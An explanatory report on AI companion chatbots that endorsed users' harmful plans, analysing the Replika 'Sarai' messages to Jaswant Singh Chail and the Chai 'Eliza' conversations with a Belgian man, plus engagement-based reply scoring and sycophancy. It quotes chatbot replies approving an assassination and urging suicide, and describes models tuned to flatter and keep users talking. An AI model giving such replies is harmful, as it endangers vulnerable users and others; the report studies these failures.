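# AI companions that endorse users' harmful plans after long affirming relationships

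## What is an AI companion, and what counts as endorsing a harmful plan?

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays one character, such as a friend, partner or mentor, in an ongoing personal relationship with its user. They talk day after day, mostly by text, and the character seems to remember earlier conversations. Well-known companion apps include Replika, Chai and Character.AI. Some users have told a companion that they meant to kill themselves or someone else, and according to chat logs or their families, the companion approved. The three best-known cases are those of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose relationship with his Replika companion lasted 23 days in 2021; a Belgian man who talked to Eliza, a character on Chai, for six weeks in 2023; and Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who talked to characters on Character.AI for about ten months, up to 2024.

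When a chatbot endorses a harmful plan after weeks of affection and role-play, the long relationship may not be the cause, even though it is the obvious explanation. If the chatbot's makers never trained it to object to such plans, it would have approved on the first day too. Clearing its memory might restore its objections if the relationship had worn them down, but not if it was never trained to object.

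Definitions of an AI companion differ over whether the maker's intention matters. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) reserves the term "companion chatbot" for products designed for a personal, ongoing relationship, and treats ChatGPT and similar programs as general-purpose chatbots that some people use for company. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its maker intended. California's statute defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). ChatGPT can qualify under this definition.

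The narrower sense of "AI companion" is more useful for studying refusals, because companion makers and general-assistant makers have often trained their models differently and promised their users different things. According to Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy group, the first words on Replika's website include "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side."

### How a companion produces a reply

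ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, picked its replies from a script by keyword, so its developer controlled in advance what it could say. Today's companions run on large language models, which compose each reply afresh. During training, such a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text. After each error, the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. When a user later sends a message, the app assembles a context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes: the description of the character, earlier messages and any saved memory. The model then writes its reply by producing a likely continuation of that text, token by token. Newer "reasoning" models generate a chain of intermediate steps before the answer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International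 AI Safety Report*, 2025).

A model's weights do not change during a chat, so even after six months of nightly conversation they hold nothing about the user. If the app left the old messages and saved notes out of the model's input, the model would respond as it would to a new user. The "relationship" can therefore affect the model only through text that the model reads again.

What the app keeps then matters a good deal. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system for companions that replaces the full history with summaries of past sessions, records of particular episodes and a running profile of the user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how such systems work, found that companions and assistants share memory mechanisms, but that companions more explicitly keep a history of the relationship, and that some record what the system has inferred about the user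 as well as what he said. The user cannot tell from a familiar-sounding reply whether it draws on something he said or something the system inferred. A stored note such as "he is happiest when I back his decisions" (an invented example) could enter the context of every later reply without his ever seeing it.

Most replies, though, need very little of the past. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of ten real relationships between people and an AI companion, only 3.4% of sampled messages draw on anything outside the current thread. Those messages reach back a median of 2,157 messages. Ten relationships are a small sample, but the figures suggest that the whole history doesn't bear on every answer.

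*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Chai's developers, describes in unusual detail how their companion chatbot works. They started from GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion weights, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. Each "character" on the platform is this same chatbot with a different prompt. For each turn, the chatbot drafts four replies, a smaller model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The developers trained the scoring model on signs of engagement, chiefly whether the user kept writing and whether they asked for a different reply. In live tests, this method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. The scoring doesn't measure whether a reply is good for the user. It also doesn't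 depend on a long history with the user, because in the version that worked best, the scoring model read only the last 256 tokens, or roughly two hundred words.

A relationship with a companion doesn't change the model's weights unless the company retrains the model on users' messages and ratings, as some do. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai frequently retrained its base model on recent conversations and could use ratings to update the scoring model. Replika invites users to mark single messages with a thumbs up or down so that their companion will "learn and improve over time". Both companies describe updates to a shared language model, so the changes reflect the pooled habits of many users and don't give each user a private model shaped by months of their own conversations.

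### Safety training, filters and sycophancy

A model that has only learned to continue text has no tendency to decline anything. If the text so far reads like a love story in which one partner confides a terrible plan, a reply that supports the plan is a plausible continuation. Ordinary safety training then teaches the model to decline, using examples and ratings of mostly short exchanges. Developers write sample answers for the model to imitate, or have people compare several replies and then reward the model for the kind they prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies differ widely in how much of this work they do. Replika, in an undated post titled *Creating a safe Replika experience*, describes a set of several hundred sample answers on violence, abuse, discrimination and similar topics, and judges that the result worked "reasonably well in short contexts".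 According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has since early 2023 trained the models behind ChatGPT not to give self-harm instructions, and instead to acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that for a later update the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, by its own measurements, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%.

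Filters are programs that run outside the model and check messages. A classifier sorts a text into categories, and the app then blocks the reply or replaces it with a prewritten one. Replika sorts both users' messages and its model's drafts into five classes (safe, unsafe, romantic, insult, self-harm) and answers self-harm with curated responses. In the post, Replika mentions no equivalent automatic switch for threats against other people. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers flag, but acknowledges that some have slipped through because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. At Chai, Lu and colleagues ran thousands of logged conversations through each new character before release and discarded characters whose answers a classifier marked as unsafe. They then measured the platform's safety by the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of sexual, violent,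 hateful and self-harm terms. This measure would count "I'm proud of you" as harmless whatever the user had said. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot weaken as a relationship grows, but it will also miss a danger that only earlier messages reveal.

Training on ratings can also push a model away from refusal. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces it to the stage when developers use human feedback to make a model helpful. Replika gives much the same explanation for its own product. It says users upvote replies that agree with them, and the model learns from those votes and may end up agreeing too much. It may even agree with a user who says he is not good enough. The committee also cites a study by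 Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which models validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than human respondents did. A model can be sycophantic in its first reply to a new user, so an endorsement that comes after months of affection may not be a result of the long relationship.

### Grades of response to a disclosed plan

Suppose a man has written to his AI companion every evening since spring, and one night he writes, "On Friday I am going to hurt the man who got me fired." The companion could oppose the plan, help him carry it out, or respond somewhere in between.

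| Grade | What the reply does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | Opposes the plan or points to help | "Please don't. Will you call someone tonight, before you do anything else?" |
| Acknowledging | Responds to the feeling and takes no position on the plan | "You have been carrying this anger for such a long time." |
| Failing to object | Treats the plan as settled and moves on | "Friday, then. And what are you doing at the weekend?" |
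| Approving | Praises the plan or urges him on | "You're right to do it. I'm proud of you." |
| Helping | Contributes something to carrying it out | "I'll remind you on Friday morning, so that you don't back out." |

A reply is a refusal if it declines to go along with the plan, and only the discouraging reply does. Approving the plan and helping with it both count as endorsement. The two grades in between, acknowledging the feeling and failing to object, are neither refusal nor endorsement, and they cause most of the difficulty in classifying real transcripts. A good listener would often acknowledge the feeling first, and a reply that then steers the man toward help is a refusal of the kind that OpenAI describes. Acknowledgment alone does not change the plan. Failing to object is worse, since the man may well take silence for consent, but counting it as endorsement would blame the companion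 for a view it never expressed.

The same reply can also get a different grade depending on what the user has said. If the man had written only "I'm finally going to settle things on Friday", the reply "I'm proud of you" might be kind support before a difficult phone call. It would be an endorsement if he had explained the week before that settling things meant carrying out a harmful plan. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on relational risks in companionship, makes a similar point about detecting unhealthy dependence, where a single supportive response may be appropriate in itself. The bill before the California committee addresses this ambiguity by covering any statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, and it requires operators to judge this by contextual analysis and not by keywords alone.

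### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

When a companion endorses a harmful plan, at least four explanations are possible. The following chapters use these four to sort the evidence, as a working division rather than an established classification.

**Absent refusal** means that nobody effectively trained the system to decline such a plan. In that case, the man's companion would have approved the plan on the first evening, so the months since spring don't explain its approval.

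A **missed refusal** occurs when a system that could decline a harmful plan doesn't, because the plan was veiled or looked like fiction. The companion would have objected to the word "hurt" but let "settle things" pass. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a request that seems ordinary on its own may mean something quite different when considered with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, which may be in a separate conversation.

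**Exposure** is risk that builds up through repetition. Each reply has the same small chance of being bad, so at least one bad reply becomes likely over thousands of messages, even if the companion itself doesn't change.

**Erosion** means that the chance of the companion endorsing a harmful plan rises because of what has accumulated in its history with the user. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar effect in ChatGPT. Its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and as a conversation lengthens, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later.

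Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking when the companion first approved the plan, how it responds to the same message from a new account, and how the failure rate changes with the number of messages already exchanged.

| Explanation | Same message from a fresh account | First approval | Failure rate by message number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent refusal | Approval, often at the first try | At or near the first disclosure | High from the start, and flat |
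| Missed refusal | Refusal of the plain wording, approval of the veiled one | When the veiled or fictional wording first appears | Follows the wording |
| Exposure | Refusal nearly always, with a rare failure over many tries | At any point, so more probably in a long relationship | Low and flat |
| Erosion | Refusal | Late, after refusals of similar messages | Rising |

Exposure and erosion are easy to confuse because under both, users with the longest histories are the most likely to have received a bad reply. Only the rate of bad replies per message distinguishes them, since it rises under erosion but not under exposure. Even that rate can mislead when it comes from real logs, because people change how they write. A user who was refused in May may describe the same plan less directly in August, and if the companion misses it, the result will look like erosion. A cleaner test is to insert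 an identical message at different points in a history, or to present it with and without the history.

A change of model can produce the same false impression. If a company retrains or replaces its model during a ten-month relationship, a companion that rejected a plan in the first month may approve it in the tenth because the weights are different, regardless of the conversations in between. The fresh account must send its message to the same version of the model, preferably in the same week. In most of the real cases, nobody is known to have run this test at the time, and on a platform that retrains as often as Chai did, that version may no longer exist. The date of the first approval is then usually the best evidence available from a chat log.

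## What did the Replika companion say to Jaswant Singh Chail?

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous 23 days he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika, and Sarai had approved of his plan. It had also told him that his purpose was to live, which he later gave as his reason for surrendering.

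Chail pleaded guilty, but the judge still had to decide when Chail had become mentally ill, and heard psychiatric evidence over six days. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) therefore sets out the case by date, including the main exchanges with Sarai, the Replika companion, so readers can check when it first approved of his plan.

### A plan older than the companion

Chail had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018, and said that the 1919 massacre there, in which British troops fired on a crowd of Indians, had angered him. He told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he formed a plan to give his life purpose by killing the Queen in revenge. Between February and April he applied to several armed services and to the Ministry of Defence Police, and he accepted that he made some of the applications to get close to the royal family. None led to a job. In September he searched the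 internet for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is a royal residence), and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika about three weeks later, on 2 December.

Chail's accounts of when he formed the plan differ. In a journal he kept as a draft email, he traced the idea to his schooldays, but he may have rewritten parts of the journal to suit a story. He told a different psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months and had exaggerated the time in his earlier accounts. Even by this shortest account, he began before November, so Sarai can't have given him the idea. It could still have strengthened his resolve, affected his timing or given him another reason to go through with it.

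### Sarai's replies, by date

The judge's remarks quote Chail often but Sarai very little. They date his first disclosure to 5 December and his naming of the Queen to 17 December, but leave out Sarai's replies to both. The prosecution made those replies public by reading from the chats in court on 5 July 2023 and sharing messages with journalists. *Teen who plotted to kill Queen with crossbow at Windsor Castle* (Soteriou, 2023) prints the longest run of them. *‘Assassin’ who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow at Windsor* (Pennink, 2023) adds a few lines from the same hearing, and the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reproduces some of the messages.

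According to the judge's dates, twelve days passed between the opening of Soteriou's version and the lines about the Queen, although it looks like one unbroken conversation. The table below dates the replies quoted in the press by matching Chail's messages to those in the judge's remarks.

| Date | Chail's message | Sarai's reply | Where the reply comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December | Says he is an assassin; asks whether Sarai still loves him and thinks him a good person | "I'm impressed"; "Yeah, you are very good"; "Absolutely I do" | Prosecution, as reported by Soteriou and Pennink |
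| 9 December | None recorded before Sarai's question | "How do you feel about role play?", then a suggestion of a romantic one | Hilliard, citing a psychiatrist's evidence |
| 11 December | Says he will probably die achieving his purpose | Wants to prevent that; his purpose is to live | Hilliard, in paraphrase |
| 13 December | Asks whether he is mad, delusional, insecure or all three | Does not think so | Hilliard, in paraphrase |
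| 17 December | Says his purpose is to assassinate the Queen | "That's very wise"; later, "Yes, you can do it" | Prosecution, as reported by BBC and Soteriou |
| 18 December | Says Sarai loves him because of its programming | "I'm a robot through and through" | Hilliard, citing a psychiatrist's evidence |
| 19 December | Not recorded | Their love is real | Hilliard, citing a psychiatrist's evidence |
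| 22 December | Asks whether he can go after his target earlier than planned | Reassures him that this would be all right | Hilliard, in paraphrase |
| 24 December | Says he will die tomorrow | Would never let that happen, but agrees they will be together in death | Hilliard, in paraphrase |

On 5 December Chail had been talking to Sarai for three days. He had not named a target, so the reply expressed approval of him rather than of a particular plan. In Soteriou's version, Sarai also says that it likes the idea of assassins, and agrees when Chail points out that assassins kill people. The judge doesn't mention those lines, so their date is less certain. If they are from the same evening, Sarai had expressed approval of killing in general within a week of their first conversation.

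The exchange of 17 December is much harder to read as harmless, because Sarai's replies are endorsement by any definition. According to The Journal's *Man who broke into Windsor Castle with crossbow to kill late Queen*, Chail swore Sarai to secrecy before naming the Queen. Sarai called his purpose "very wise" and, when he asked why, told him that he was very well trained. He then asked whether he would be able to do it, even at Windsor, and Sarai said yes. The BBC's copy of the messages also includes stage directions, a convention of written role-play, with a nod before the first reply and a smile before the second. Melley's (2023) *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* places the exchange about a week before the arrest, which agrees with the judge's date for Chail's messages.

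Sarai objected to Chail's death on 11 and 24 December, but it did not object to the killing of the Queen in any published reply. His death was also part of the plan, since he expected the castle guards to shoot him, and one of the psychiatrists described the plan as a "heroic" murder-suicide. Sarai's reply of 11 December therefore rejected half the plan. On Christmas Eve, it objected again and then, in the same conversation, accepted his hope of a reunion after death.

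Sarai's answers about its own nature were just as inconsistent. When Chail suggested that its love was only programming, Sarai agreed that it was a robot, but a day later it said that their love was real. Most of its known replies go along with whatever he had just written, and the main exceptions are its objections to his dying.

Two other exchanges came close to practical help. On 22 December, the day Sarai reassured him about acting early, Chail booked a train ticket to Windsor, though the judge's remarks don't establish which came first. Chail wrote in his journal that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had information about the Queen's movements, and the judge makes no finding that this reply affected where Chail went.

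The published lines are a tiny part of the log. The Irish Examiner's *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen Elizabeth* reports that Chail and the companion exchanged 5,280 messages, which is about 230 a day. The prosecution chose what to read out, and the judge referred only to "some extracts". The rest of the log may contain other refusals, or many more endorsements.

### The reply he remembered in the castle grounds

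Police interviewed Chail on 25 and 28 February 2022, after a doctor at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, confirmed that he was fit to be interviewed. He said that he had been hiding in what he saw as the perfect position when he began to think about what he was doing. Then he remembered what Sarai had told him: "earlier in the month she told me my purpose is to live". He said he realised that his purpose wasn't to kill anyone, and he walked up to the armed officer without caring whether he would be shot or arrested. In the second interview, the police asked whether he had given himself up because the plan was going to fail. He said no, and repeated that killing wasn't his purpose and that he was not a killer.

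The chats support part of this. On 11 December, Sarai told him that his purpose was to live, and "purpose" was his own word for the assassination. He seems to have thought a reply about his survival applied to the Queen's as well.

This account may be unreliable, because he gave it two months later, as a suspect, and a voluntary change of heart was in his interest. On the day of his arrest he told a nurse that his purpose was to kill the Queen and then be killed by others. A day later, hospital staff again recorded him saying that killing her was his life's purpose. The notes may describe what he believed before he gave up, but they don't record the change of mind he later described. At 08:06 he also sent his sister and about thirty other people a video in which he threatened to kill the Queen, only four minutes before he surrendered, by the judge's account. Either he changed his mind in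 those few minutes, or he sent the video after deciding to walk out, perhaps still expecting the officers to shoot him.

The judge nevertheless accepted the core of the account. He concluded that Chail remembered what Sarai had said about living "and so he abandoned his plan". This was a single discouraging reply among thousands of messages, but it apparently still mattered to him two weeks later. The judge states no comparable effect for any of the approving replies. Sarai still endorsed the plan, and the judge was discussing Chail's mental state at that point, not assigning responsibility to a chatbot. But the evidence that Sarai's words helped to stop the attack is at least as direct as the evidence that they helped to bring it about.

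### The psychiatrists and the judge

Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Hafferty and then Dr Christian Brown had led Chail's treatment at Broadmoor, and both thought he was psychotic at the time of the offences, meaning he had lost contact with reality. Professor Nigel Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, interviewed him for four hours and disagreed.

Much of the dispute concerned what Chail believed Sarai, his Replika companion, was. Since childhood he had experienced four figures, three male and one female, whom he came to call angels. He identified the female one with Sarai. *Star Wars 'crossbow assassin' admitted being on mission targeting Queen Elizabeth* (Rushton, 2023) reports that Brown told the court Chail saw the app as "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai". Hafferty noted that for several months after his arrest, Chail had described the chatbot as real and as someone he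 could see and hear.

Blackwood thought the figures were comforting fantasies that Chail could summon at will and knew were unreal. On this view, Chail treated Sarai as a person only in the way that people commonly attribute human qualities to chatbots. Blackwood cited chats in which Chail wondered whether Sarai loved him only because she was programmed to. Hafferty replied that Chail had asked the question but not accepted the answer, since he still expected to join Sarai after death. The judge saw merit in this argument. He added that Sarai disappeared only after Chail began antipsychotic medication, and that Chail should have been able to call her back if he had controlled her.

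The experts disagreed less about the chatbot's influence. Brown thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to have given. Blackwood, who rejected the diagnosis of psychosis, still thought that the supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce the defendant's intentions". Hafferty listed the emotional and sexual relationship with the chatbot among the signs of Chail's decline, but the judge's summary records no opinion from him on the effect of its replies. Chail himself told Brown that the angels, including Sarai, had never told him to assassinate the Queen and had "just encouraged him". He also said that joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

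The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and that his psychosis had begun in September at the earliest. By Christmas he had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because he had formed it earlier in 2021, when he was well. On what had prompted the attack, the judge referred to Chail's own explanation, which was his sense of injustice over Amritsar and other wrongs. The judge made no finding that Sarai's encouragement had contributed. The prosecutor said that Sarai appeared to "bolster" Chail's resolve, and several newspapers repeated this.

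Chail received nine years in custody and a further five years on extended licence. The judge shortened the terms because of his mental disorder and guilty pleas, and didn't count the chatbot's influence as a separate reason for leniency. The CPS's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty* explains that Chail is under a hybrid order, which keeps him at Broadmoor until he is well enough to move to prison.

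### What Replika was running in December 2021

The court heard a great deal about Chail's mental state, but the judge's remarks contain almost nothing about how Sarai worked. The most detailed account of Replika's technology from this period is a set of Russian slides by Fedorenko, a Replika engineer, titled *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). Replika's developers had begun testing GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in 2020. They liked its replies but objected to the price, the lack of direct access to the model and the need to comply with OpenAI's terms of use, so they built their own system from GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that anyone could download.

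The engineers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Twitter conversations and measured success with real users by the share of replies that received a thumbs up. They then trained the model on old GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted, and moved to a version with 1.5 billion weights, which received a higher share of upvotes than GPT-3. The system drafted about ten candidate replies to each message. Fedorenko's slides describe no training to decline harmful requests and no safety filter, though a talk about cost and quality might have left these out. Still, the stated target was upvotes, and Replika later acknowledged that upvotes pull the model toward agreement.

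The slides also mention a limit on the length of the model's input and output, with the remark that 100 tokens, or about 75 words, is enough. If this limit applied to Sarai, the model's input when it called the assassination plan "very wise" couldn't have included the conversation of 5 December, or even most of what Chail had written that evening. Some other part of the app might have carried older facts forward, though the slides don't mention one.

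The version that answered Chail was likely a fine-tuned GPT-2, but this isn't certain. The slides refer to events of 2021 without giving the date each model went into use.

It is even harder to establish what safeguards Replika had at the time. In an undated post on safety, the company says it trained the model on sample answers "last year", which taught it, among other things, not to condone violence. The post mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, so "last year" would mean 2021 only if Replika published the post in the final weeks of 2022. The training more likely came after Chail's arrest. The post does not say when Replika began using the message classifier or the prewritten replies about self-harm.

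Those prewritten replies might explain why Sarai objected when Chail talked about dying but not when he talked about killing the Queen. If a version of them existed in December 2021, the first topic could have triggered one, while the second went to a model trained to please him. Replika's current help page also describes a mix of language models and scripted dialogue. But no published source identifies which part of the system produced any given reply, and the BBC reported that Replika had not responded to its requests for comment.

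### Did the relationship wear down a refusal?

The dates count against the idea that affection and shared history eroded Sarai's refusals. If they had, we would expect Sarai to object to violence early on and approve later. But its earliest known reply on the subject, three days into the relationship, was already approving. That reply came four days before Sarai proposed role-play, so the proposal can't explain it. The known objections came afterwards, and on Christmas Eve, after three weeks of intimate conversation, Sarai still began by saying that it would never let Chail die.

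Nobody knows how Sarai would have answered if Chail had stated his plan plainly on the first evening. His message of 5 December was a claim about himself, which could have been the start of a game, and he didn't name a real victim until 17 December. By then he and Sarai had exchanged many romantic messages, and a model that was able to refuse might have treated the plan as part of a story. There is no public record of anyone sending the same words to a new Replika account at the time.

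The explanation that needs the fewest assumptions is that the model never had a tendency to refuse. A small model trained on Twitter conversations and rewarded for upvotes would probably have approved of an assassin at any point in the month. If the very short input limit applied, the model could have read hardly any of the earlier conversation, which makes it even less likely that the long relationship eroded a tendency to refuse. A rare slip among thousands of otherwise sound replies fits the evidence less well, because Sarai approved on 5 December, again when Chail named the Queen, and again when he asked about acting early. None of this is proof, because the sample of messages is small and selective.

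Chail's side of the conversation did change. On 5 December he asked whether Sarai could still love an assassin. By 22 December he expected to join her by dying, and wrote that they would soon be "together forever". His psychosis may have been deepening over the same weeks, so we can't tell from the chats how much of this change was due to Sarai. But the same few words of approval probably influenced him more by the end of the month, even if the model was no more likely to produce them.

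## What happened between the Belgian user and Chai's Eliza?

A Belgian health researcher in his thirties died by suicide in early 2023, after six weeks of intense conversation with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. La Libre made the case public that March in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), a newspaper report based on an interview with his widow and the chat logs she found after his death. The report uses the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple to protect their two young children.

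### Six weeks with Eliza

Pierre's troubles began long before he used the chatbot. Claire said everything had been fine until about two years earlier, when he became anxious about climate change. He suspended his doctorate, read everything he could find on the climate and withdrew from his family. He no longer saw any human solution, so he placed his hopes in technology and AI. He became very religious. During a difficult period a year earlier, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment.

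Pierre's conversations with Eliza started with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what technology could do about them. Soon he was writing to it morning and evening. La Libre's journalist, who had access to the logs, found that Eliza agreed with his reasoning almost every time, flattered him and "never contradicted him". When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it also told him that they were dead. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". A little later it promised to stay with him forever and added, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise."

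Claire told La Libre that the conversation turned mystical, and that Pierre proposed giving up his life if Eliza would look after the planet and use AI to rescue humanity. La Libre does not print Eliza's answer.

The newspaper printed their last exchange. Eliza asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and he said he probably hadn't been ready. He told it he had once felt suicidal after reading a Bible verse he took as a sign from Eliza. Eliza asked whether he still wanted to join it. He said yes and asked for a hug, and Eliza replied, "Certainly."

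### How much the published messages can support

Eliza's last questions to Pierre are best classed as endorsement, not just a failure to object, although no published line explicitly tells him to kill himself. Asking why he had not died sooner treats his death as overdue, and asking whether he still wanted to join Eliza offers him a reward for it.

The line about paradise is harder to classify. The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* (2023) presents it as Eliza's response to suicidal thoughts, but La Libre places it shortly after the question about Claire and doesn't print the message just before it. The reply endorsed Pierre's plan if he had already spoken of dying to be with Eliza, but otherwise it may have been ordinary romantic talk.

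Other retellings made stronger claims than the original report. In a caption in Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot*, Eliza repeatedly urges Pierre to kill himself. *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, published by the Inquirer, has the chatbot suggest the sacrifice instead of Pierre. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* stays closer to La Libre, reporting that Pierre proposed the sacrifice and that Eliza did not try to dissuade him from acting on his suicidal thoughts.

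Two experts described more than La Libre printed. Mieke De Ketelaere, who teaches AI ethics and had put the family in touch with La Libre, told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that the first exchanges were fairly standard and that once the word suicide had come up, the chat went on as if nothing had happened. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told Le Soir that the chat history included concrete exchanges about how a suicide might be carried out. That would count as help and not only approval, but those messages have not been printed, and it is unclear whether he had read the logs himself.

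Other journalists could not check any of this, as Tim Verheyden of the Flemish broadcaster VRT explains in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks before La Libre reported it. VRT asked the family's intermediary whether earlier psychological problems, a psychosis or medication might have affected Pierre's behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT then dropped out of the planned interview. Verheyden concluded that the published excerpt showed at most that the chatbot "did not stop the man".

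Claire is convinced that Pierre would still be alive without Eliza, and La Libre reports that a psychiatrist he saw occasionally felt the same. Their view deserves weight because both knew him, but neither could know what he would have done otherwise. He had also been in crisis a year before he first opened the app.

A judge set out the main exchanges in Chail's case by date, but La Libre gives no dates for Pierre's, so nobody outside the family and the newspaper can tell when Eliza first went along with his talk of dying. The best available evidence is the journalist's remark that Eliza never contradicted him. If that was true for all six weeks, Eliza did not refuse at first and then give in as the relationship developed.

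### How Chai's system chose a reply

La Libre's introduction wrongly says that Eliza used ChatGPT technology. Chai had built the chatbot on GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further. Eliza therefore lacked any training about suicide that OpenAI had given ChatGPT, unless Chai had added something similar.

The clearest account of what Chai did add is the paper by Irvine and colleagues on the scoring model that chooses among the chatbot's drafts. To train it, the developers used 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each reply, the data included how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether they pressed the button for a different answer. In the version that retained the most users, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and did not press the button. No person judged what the reply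 said. A reply that persuaded someone to stop chatting and call a friend would have counted as bad, as would a boring reply.

The scoring model learned to predict these labels from the reply and the text just before it. The chatbot's four drafts differed because it picked its words partly at random. The app sent the draft with the highest estimated chance of a good label.

The developers tested this by randomly assigning users to the chatbot with or without the scoring model and comparing conversation lengths over about twelve hours. If a scoring model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and counted who was still using the app up to thirty days later. A model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue raised retention on day 30 by 12.1%. A model that predicted whether the user would continue and also not ask for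 another reply raised it by 30.3% and lengthened conversations by 16.8%. These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would have come back without the scoring, a 30.3% gain means about 13 came back with it.

These tests measured whether the scoring kept people talking in mostly short chats, not how it affected someone like Pierre, who had written every day for six weeks. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, and only 0.1% had more than 5,000. The developers left out any conversation with more than 100 messages because a few very long ones would have distorted the average.

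The paper doesn't report whether the scoring model scored agreement higher. In an invented example, a user describes a plan to harm himself, and each of four drafts has a 10% chance of approving it and otherwise objects. If approving drafts always score higher, he sees an objection only when all four drafts object. The chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so he receives approval 34% of the time. If objections always score higher, he receives approval only when all four drafts approve, which happens once in 10,000 times.

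| Share of drafts that approve (invented) | Share of sent replies that approve, if approval scores higher | The same, if objection scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |

The same chatbot could therefore seem reckless or fairly careful depending on what the scoring model rewarded. More drafts would strengthen the effect, and with sixteen, the 10% in the example would become 81%. Chai found that sixteen drafts lengthened conversations further but kept to four because of the cost and delay.

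Approval plausibly scored higher, since people often leave or ask for another answer when they dislike the one they got. But a distressed person might also write a long reply to "Please don't. What happened today?", and the scoring model would then have learned to favour that message. Selection can only choose among the replies the chatbot drafts, so at most it amplified a tendency already in the model.

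Nobody has shown that this exact system answered Pierre, though the timing fits. The paper appeared in March 2023, the month of La Libre's report, and describes live tests on the app. Chai's founders gave a similar account in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023). One of them, Thomas Rialan, said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Eliza's character description is also unknown. The app's default chatbot was named Eliza, but users had made several others with the same name and different personalities.

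De Ketelaere suspected that people had been feeding human dialogue into the chatbot to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense. She pointed to replies such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks". But Chai's model was trained on novels, and such a model writes lines like these on its own, so the replies don't show that a person was involved.

### The reporters' new conversations

If six weeks of intimacy had caused Eliza to stop refusing, the chatbot should still have refused new users. A new conversation is therefore the natural control, and reporters ran a rough version of this test within days of learning about the case.

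For De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), journalists created a new Chai character called Shirley and pretended to be depressed. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times. Moments later it suggested that the user become a criminal, then kill someone, and then kill himself. When the journalist asked whether it really thought he should, Shirley answered, "If you want to die, go ahead." The app suggested no helpline in this conversation or in the journalists' earlier ones about suicide. Its filter covered sexual content, and users could switch it off.

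Vice's reporter also tried the app and received information about ways to die "with very little prompting". Both conversations produced endorsement without weeks of affectionate exchanges beforehand.

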